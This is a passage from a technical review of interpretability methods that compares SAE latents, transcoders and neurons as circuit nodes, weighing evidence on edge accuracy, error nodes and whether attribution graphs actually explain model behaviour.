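The circuit-tracer library from the ARENA exercises uses transcoders, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the original MLPs. If it used SAE latents, it would have to, and every edge across an MLP would be a local approximation.

### What the training costs, and a test on GPT-2

Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a cross-layer transcoder takes "significant up-front cost and effort", though a researcher can reuse it for every later circuit. Their largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million latents. The same steps for building circuits also work with ordinary transcoders or even neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues say these still give useful insights.

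Goodfire's smaller replication, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents in each of 12 layers. Every latent needs an output direction for its own layer and for each later one, so the transcoder has about 3.4 billion weights, compared with about 120 million in GPT-2 small itself. A set of ordinary transcoders with as many latents would need about 0.9 billion. The replacement model reached 59% token accuracy with 79 latents active on average.

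Goodfire built a graph for the greater-than task from the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The graph contained relevant latents. The one with the largest effect on the answer "18" activates in ordinary text just before the larger years in a list of dates. In the task, however, it promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, whereas the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described adjust to the starting year. Another latent affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third, fairly influential latent wrongly promoted small numbers.

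Unexpectedly, one latent promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it is active before the second half of a contrast, such as after "pros and". Goodfire's researchers call the picture "somewhat less clean" than the one from neurons. They chose the latents from one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many, so more prompts might make the picture cleaner. With the transcoder, the researchers at Goodfire found relevant latents without the laborious experiments behind the original analysis, but neurons gave the simpler account in this case, where the answer was already known.

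### Training SAEs for sparse connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original MLP and change the SAEs. Ordinary training makes few latents active, but nothing in it encourages an output latent to depend on only a few input latents. They train one SAE on the MLP's input and one on its output together, and add a penalty on the connections between them:

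loss = input error + output error + (λ/k²) · Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is the number of latents that each SAE keeps active.

With 32,000 latents on each side, J has about a billion entries per token, but only the entries between active latents matter, and with k = 32 there are 1,024 of them. For MLPs of the type in GPT-2, these entries can be computed with three matrix multiplications and a few steps that take little compute. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes. Training one ordinary SAE took 33, so an ordinary pair would take about 66, and the penalty adds about 6 minutes.

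With a moderate penalty, far fewer derivatives exceeded a small threshold, reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the latents scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability. Most connections were also close to linear. When Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input latent (the median activation is 2.5), the derivative almost exactly predicted how much the output latent changed for 97.7% of pairs. This supports using gradient attribution through an MLP, but it doesn't fully answer Dunefsky and colleagues, because the test changes one latent while the rest of the input stays the same, and the derivative could still differ on another sentence.

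The sparsity result itself is harder to interpret. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a post announcing the work, questioned the finding that trained models have sparser derivatives than randomly initialised ones. If an MLP's output merely shrank during training, every derivative would shrink too and fewer would exceed the threshold, but the connections would be no sparser. The post had already raised a related problem, that the penalty makes derivatives smaller in general. The author agreed with much of the criticism and suggested dividing by a measure dominated by the largest entries, but left the proper measure to future work.

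Another commenter wanted a clear improvement on some interpretability measure or a compelling example. The paper has neither, and its method covers one MLP layer at a time, so nobody can yet compare its circuits with those from transcoders.

### Neurons, measured in a different place

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether circuits need learned latents. They reran Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs per task to find circuits and 40 other pairs to test them.

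Arora and colleagues first changed which MLP activations they counted as neurons. An MLP computes a wide hidden layer, applies its nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, and then multiplies the result by an output projection matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. The original baseline used coordinates after this projection. They used the hidden units before it, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They think this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit individually, which encourages the model to use single units for particular jobs. The projection mixes the units together, and nothing ties a concept to one coordinate of the result.

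With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. The second change, an attribution rule called RelP, closed the gap. RelP runs the model normally but simplifies the backward pass:

- It holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant, as in attribution graphs.
- The nonlinearity in Llama's MLPs is x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) constant, so the slope is just σ(x).
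- Where the model multiplies two computed quantities, RelP halves the gradient to each. Otherwise, activation times gradient would credit the whole product to both factors and count it twice.

A neuron's score is then its change in activation between the two sentences, multiplied by this simplified gradient of the metric. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in the same experiment. It needs no SAE and has no error node, because the neurons are the MLP's actual hidden units. All the ablation tests used the original model, so the simplified gradients affect only which neurons are selected for the circuit.

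The original objection to SAE latents largely does not apply to neurons either. In a plain MLP, a neuron's direct contribution to a later neuron's input is its activation times a fixed dot product, as with a transcoder, apart from normalisation. In a gated MLP like Llama's, each neuron has two input directions, so there are two such products.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic had used a cross-layer transcoder to find the same categories in a different model. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

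### The neuron debate of late 2026

The usual argument against neurons is that each responds to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's alignment research, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the last of the four Gospels.

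This supports using neurons as nodes but also exposes a weakness in how people label them. The standard automatic description of that neuron covers when it is active and doesn't mention "John". Arora and colleagues took their descriptions from the same source, so some of their labels may also miss what a neuron does.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) reached a similar view of neurons in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most of the model's neurons have one main role. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert MLPs to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

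Defenders of latents can reply that Arora and colleagues used publicly available SAEs when they found that neuron and latent circuits were about the same size, and that better SAEs might give smaller circuits. A circuit of 200 neurons may also be hard to read, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Marks and colleagues found that people rated latents as much clearer than neurons, but they too counted coordinates after the projection as neurons, so the comparison needs repeating with hidden units.

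Circuit size may also be a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number grew about twentyfold. These counts include everything the model needs to predict a token, and a circuit for one metric can be much smaller. Still, they suggest that the small circuits for agreement may not be typical of what large models do.

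I think the best reply to the case for neurons is that they exist only inside MLPs. SAEs can also be trained on attention outputs and the residual stream, which have no nonlinearity that would give single coordinates a meaning. Even Linsefors (2026), who argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that MLP neurons don't pack in extra features along almost perpendicular directions, expects the residual stream to do so. If that is right, neurons could replace latents inside the MLPs, but latents would still have a role everywhere else.

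## Where the positions part: edge accuracy, error nodes and explanation

The choice between latents, transcoders and neurons matters only if the graph describes the model correctly. Defenders and critics of SAE circuits disagree about how accurate the edges are, how much unexplained computation the error nodes contain, and whether the graph helps people understand the model's behaviour.

### Gradient estimates against real interventions

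Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact indirect effects on 30 sentences from the relative-clause task, for both latents and error nodes. Attribution patching was accurate except in early layers, where it underestimated effects. This led them to use integrated gradients, which did much better in those layers. The paper has no similar check for edges, which it estimates with cruder gradients taken on the clean input, and a node can have the right score while its edges link it to the wrong upstream latents.

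Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, directly tested how zeroing one latent changes the latents at the next layer, which is one part of an edge. Most of the SAEs in the study were TopK SAEs, which rank all their latents by encoder value, keep the k highest positive ones and set the rest to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 latents on each token.

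Suppose k is 2 and three latents have encoder values of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49, so only the first two are active. Zeroing an upstream latent lowers the second value to 0.48. The third latent now ranks second, so its activation jumps from 0 to 0.49, while the second latent's activation falls from 0.50 to 0. The ordinary gradient estimate keeps the original selection, so it predicts that the second latent falls by 0.02 and the third stays at 0, which is barely better than predicting no change.

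In 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected. When it did, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a latent by a tenth instead of zeroing it changed the selection less often, in 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's correction, called the margin graph, adds the predicted shift to the encoder value of every latent, active or inactive, and then selects the top k again. On one public Pythia-70M pair, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the score for predicting no change. Averaging the gradient over five points before selecting again brought the error close to zero. The margin graph's advantage disappears when many latents change together. When all 16 active latents were zeroed at once, its error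 was 0.670, slightly worse than the ordinary estimate's 0.631.

ReLU SAEs have much less of this problem because a ReLU latent's activation starts from zero when it switches on, so a small shift in its encoder value gives a small activation. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, zeroing one latent moved at least one latent at the next layer across zero in 69% of cases, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change. The ordinary estimate had a median error of 0.075.

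Those ReLU SAEs come from Marks's public release and match the training settings in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, so the criticism of TopK SAEs largely doesn't apply to the original Pythia circuits. It may apply more to the Gemma circuits, because a Gemma Scope latent's activation stays at zero until its encoder value reaches a learned threshold, then jumps to that value. Unlike in a TopK SAE, other latents can't force that activation to zero. Li measured no SAEs with this kind of learned threshold.

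Li also found that exact recomputation was faster than the margin graph at the number of interventions used in the main tests. For 48 interventions at one token on an A100 GPU, recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds and the margin graph took 10.3. The ordinary graph took almost as long as the margin graph, so selecting again added very little time. Both graphs need a derivative for every active latent before they can be used for any intervention, whereas recomputation only reruns one layer of a tiny model. Recomputation was still faster at 768 interventions on the GPU, but on an Apple M4 processor the margin graph was faster from 192 interventions upward.

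These timings support extending Kramár and colleagues' procedure from nodes to edges, using gradients to draw up a shortlist and recomputation to check it.

Better predictions of the latents did not make the predicted output more accurate. Li tested this on sentence openings such as "The teacher near the cars", changing one latent at the last token in layer 3. For each change, Li put the predicted layer-4 latents into the model and compared the resulting shift in verb preference with the true shift. The mean errors below are in logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities.

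| Layer-4 latents put into the model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact latents | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact latents did worse than assuming that nothing had changed, so bad predictions of the latents can't be the main reason. The main reason is that Li's test left the error node at its old value. In the example with three latents, the swap replaces 0.50 of one direction with 0.49 of another. That changes the SAE's reconstruction a lot but hardly changes the model's activation. In the real model, the error also changes and cancels the excess. The ordinary estimate leaves out the swap, so there is much less excess for the error to cancel.

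The output test covers only one pair of SAEs and one task, but it shows that accuracy on latents can differ from accuracy on behaviour. A proper test of edges therefore has to measure the effect on the metric.

To run such a test, researchers would set the upstream node to its patch value, hold the intermediate nodes at their clean values, and record the downstream node's resulting value. They would then run the clean input again with only the downstream node set to that recorded value, and measure the metric. The edge score is supposed to estimate the change in the metric from the original clean run. Testing a few hundred edges from the labelled agreement circuits this way, in both Pythia and Gemma, would settle most of the argument.

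### What the error nodes hold

The errors accounted for 1% to 17% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' tables, but the share can be larger on other text. Li measured 17% and 22% for the two ReLU SAEs from Marks's release. Both are residual-stream SAEs, for which Marks and colleagues reported 4% to 15%. One likely reason for the difference is that the SAEs were trained on the first 128 tokens of each document, while Li sampled positions up to about 2,000 tokens.

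The share of variance an SAE fails to explain is a poor guide to how much its error matters to the model. The attention SAE in Pythia's layer 4 misses 17% of the variance, yet replacing the attention output with its reconstruction raises the model's loss by only 0.01. The residual-stream SAE after layer 3 misses 4%, but the same replacement raises the loss by 0.58.

The agreement circuits show the same pattern. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes, performance fell sharply and its maximum was much lower, however many latents the circuit contained. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. This makes sense because an attention or MLP error is part of what one block adds to the residual stream, while everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the stream. Removing the stream's error nodes therefore deprives all later layers of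 whatever its SAE misses.

A circuit's node count understates how much its error nodes can carry, because each error node is a vector but counts as one node. In Pythia-70M that vector has 512 numbers and can point in a different direction on every input. The relative-clause circuit has 86 nodes, and its 17 error nodes supply 8,704 numbers while its 69 latents supply one each.

Each of the 17 error nodes passed the node threshold, so by the gradient estimate it carries information related to the subject's number.

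It is hard to tell what information passes along an edge attached to an error node. An edge from a plural-noun latent into an error node means that the latent affects the verb by changing the unexplained part of a later activation, but it doesn't show what that change represents. An edge out of an error node means that something unexplained affects a latent that a person can read. Because the score is a single number, helpful and harmful parts of the error vector can also cancel.

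Research suggests that SAE errors are largely systematic rather than noise. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced GPT-2 small's activations either with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. They also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly.

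Li offers perhaps the clearest evidence that SAE reconstruction errors take part in the computation. When Li predicted latents two layers downstream by passing the derivative through both layers in the residual stream, the prediction error was 0.053. When the change passed only through the middle layer's latents, leaving out that layer's reconstruction error, the prediction error was 0.884, close to the score for predicting nothing. In those TopK SAEs, following a path through latents across both layers while ignoring the error nodes loses most of the effect.

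Defenders of latents can reasonably reply that the errors cannot do the task alone, since removing a few nodes from the agreement circuits eliminates the model's performance even when all the error nodes stay in place. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built from better SAEs, and they suggest using that share as a measure of SAE quality. On this view, the errors come from a temporary shortage of good latents.

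Switching to transcoders doesn't remove the problem. Because Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants, the error nodes in their attribution graphs have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher tracing a prediction backwards has to stop at an error node, whereas an SAE circuit at least shows which latents feed the error. Each constant also stays the same when a researcher changes an upstream latent, although the real error could change, as it did in Li's experiment. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, which is one of their clearest advantages.

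To test whether the shortage is temporary, researchers could train a series of larger SAEs at the sites of the 17 error nodes, recompute the circuit each time, and track how much of the effect stays in the errors. If the effect moves into latents that people can label, the errors contained ordinary latents that the smaller SAEs had missed. If it stays in the errors, as the finding about larger SAEs makes plausible, part of the mechanism doesn't fit a sparse list of directions.

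### Whether the graph explains the behaviour

A graph with accurate edges and small errors might still not explain anything. David Udell tried to use Marks and colleagues' method to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small. Udell set a demanding standard, that each node and edge should add to the explanation as one traces the graph back from the output. If the last latent before the output makes no sense, the rest of the graph can't make up for it.

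The method passed a first check by identifying a latent for words beginning with C on the prompt "Copyright (C". Udell had already found, using a different method, that this latent persists from layer to layer. For each of five prompts, Udell then looked at the latent with the largest effect just before the output.

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top latent promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing brackets, forms of "be" |
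| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Code |

Udell counted two matches, the closing bracket and "question", but the upstream edges did not help explain even these. Udell looked at the nodes that most strongly affected each latent. Two of these nodes had no clear meaning, and one was about casual exclamations. The exclamation node and one of the unclear nodes appeared in both graphs, so they can hardly explain what is specific to either prediction.

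Five prompts are too few to estimate how often the method fails, and one person judged the matches. A more generous judge would probably count the latent for surnames of Michaels as a match, which would make three out of five. On the last two prompts, the model's top prediction had a probability below 10%, so there was no confident behaviour to explain. Udell also found that many graphs contained at least one informative node, and that removing a latent with a clear meaning often had sensible effects on the output.

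Udell's set-up was less favorable to the method than the original one. Udell multiplied each activation by a single gradient, without averaging over a path, and used single prompts instead of pairs that differ in one respect. Comparing a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" removes latents that behave the same way on both inputs. With a single prompt, any node that generally helps prediction can get a high score, which could be why the same vague nodes kept appearing.

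Udell concludes that SAEs trained separately at each site are too local to combine into an explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary. Li's two-layer result gives some support to the first claim. The second is based on Anthropic's success in explaining how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers, which is a different task in a different model. When Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small itself, the greater-than graph was also messy.

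In a larger study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested a weaker requirement, that a circuit should at least recur across examples of a task and differ from the circuits of other tasks. (The first author is Michael Li; the TopK study is by Karl Li.) They tested mainly attention heads, whole MLPs and neurons, then repeated the tests on SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, using one Gemma Scope SAE for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers.

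The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two named people receives something, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of latents with a nonzero score. A task's circuit consisted of every latent kept for at least half of its examples. They then set the circuit's latents to zero on 200 other examples and measured how much accuracy fell.

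The latent circuits recurred only a little across examples of the same task. On average, a task's latent circuit covered 17.3% of a single example's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% on every task for heads and MLPs. For latents, the overlap was 41% on addition but only 2% to 5% on Boolean logic and the exam questions. Low overlap is expected on the exam questions because they cover many subjects. Using SAEs with four times as many latents did not increase overlap on the three tasks where it was highest.

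Latents did well on the second requirement. Removing a task's own latent circuit reduced accuracy on that task, as a percentage of the original, by 28.3 points more than removing another task's circuit did. The gap was 29.7 points for neurons and about zero for heads and MLPs. The latent circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth as many as the neuron circuits. This smaller size is an advantage, since a person could conceivably read 226 labels.

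A shared circuit can miss the mechanism, as in the task with two named people. Removing the 256 shared latents left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from example to example. Averaging scores over many examples, as Marks and colleagues do, could also hide such latents.

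Li and Subramani held the errors fixed at their clean values throughout, and on their prompts the errors made up 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. Removing a latent therefore left much of the original activation intact, which may make some circuits look less necessary than they are. They also removed nodes without testing any edges, so their results don't show whether the edges in a graph are correct.

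The circuit found also depends on the method and SAE. Li and Subramani compared circuits of heads and MLPs found with integrated gradients and with RelP, the simplified-gradient rule from the neuron experiments. The two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined parts, less than the 56% shared by circuits for two different tasks under integrated gradients.

Li found a related problem with the SAEs themselves by training pairs of TopK SAEs from different random seeds and trying to rebuild one pair's graph from another pair's latents. Combinations of the other pair's latents recovered 85% of the graph between active latents, measured by squared edge weights, but 47% when limited to that pair's active latents. Only a fifth of the output directions had a good match in a single latent. Two researchers with equally good SAEs could therefore draw rather different graphs of the same computation.

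Researchers could test whether the edges explain anything by giving one group of readers a labelled circuit and another group the same latents with the edges shuffled. Both groups would then predict what the model will do on new sentences when someone removes or changes a particular latent. If the readers with the real edges predict better, the graph explains something that a list of latents doesn't. If the two groups do equally well, the useful part of a circuit is its list of nodes.
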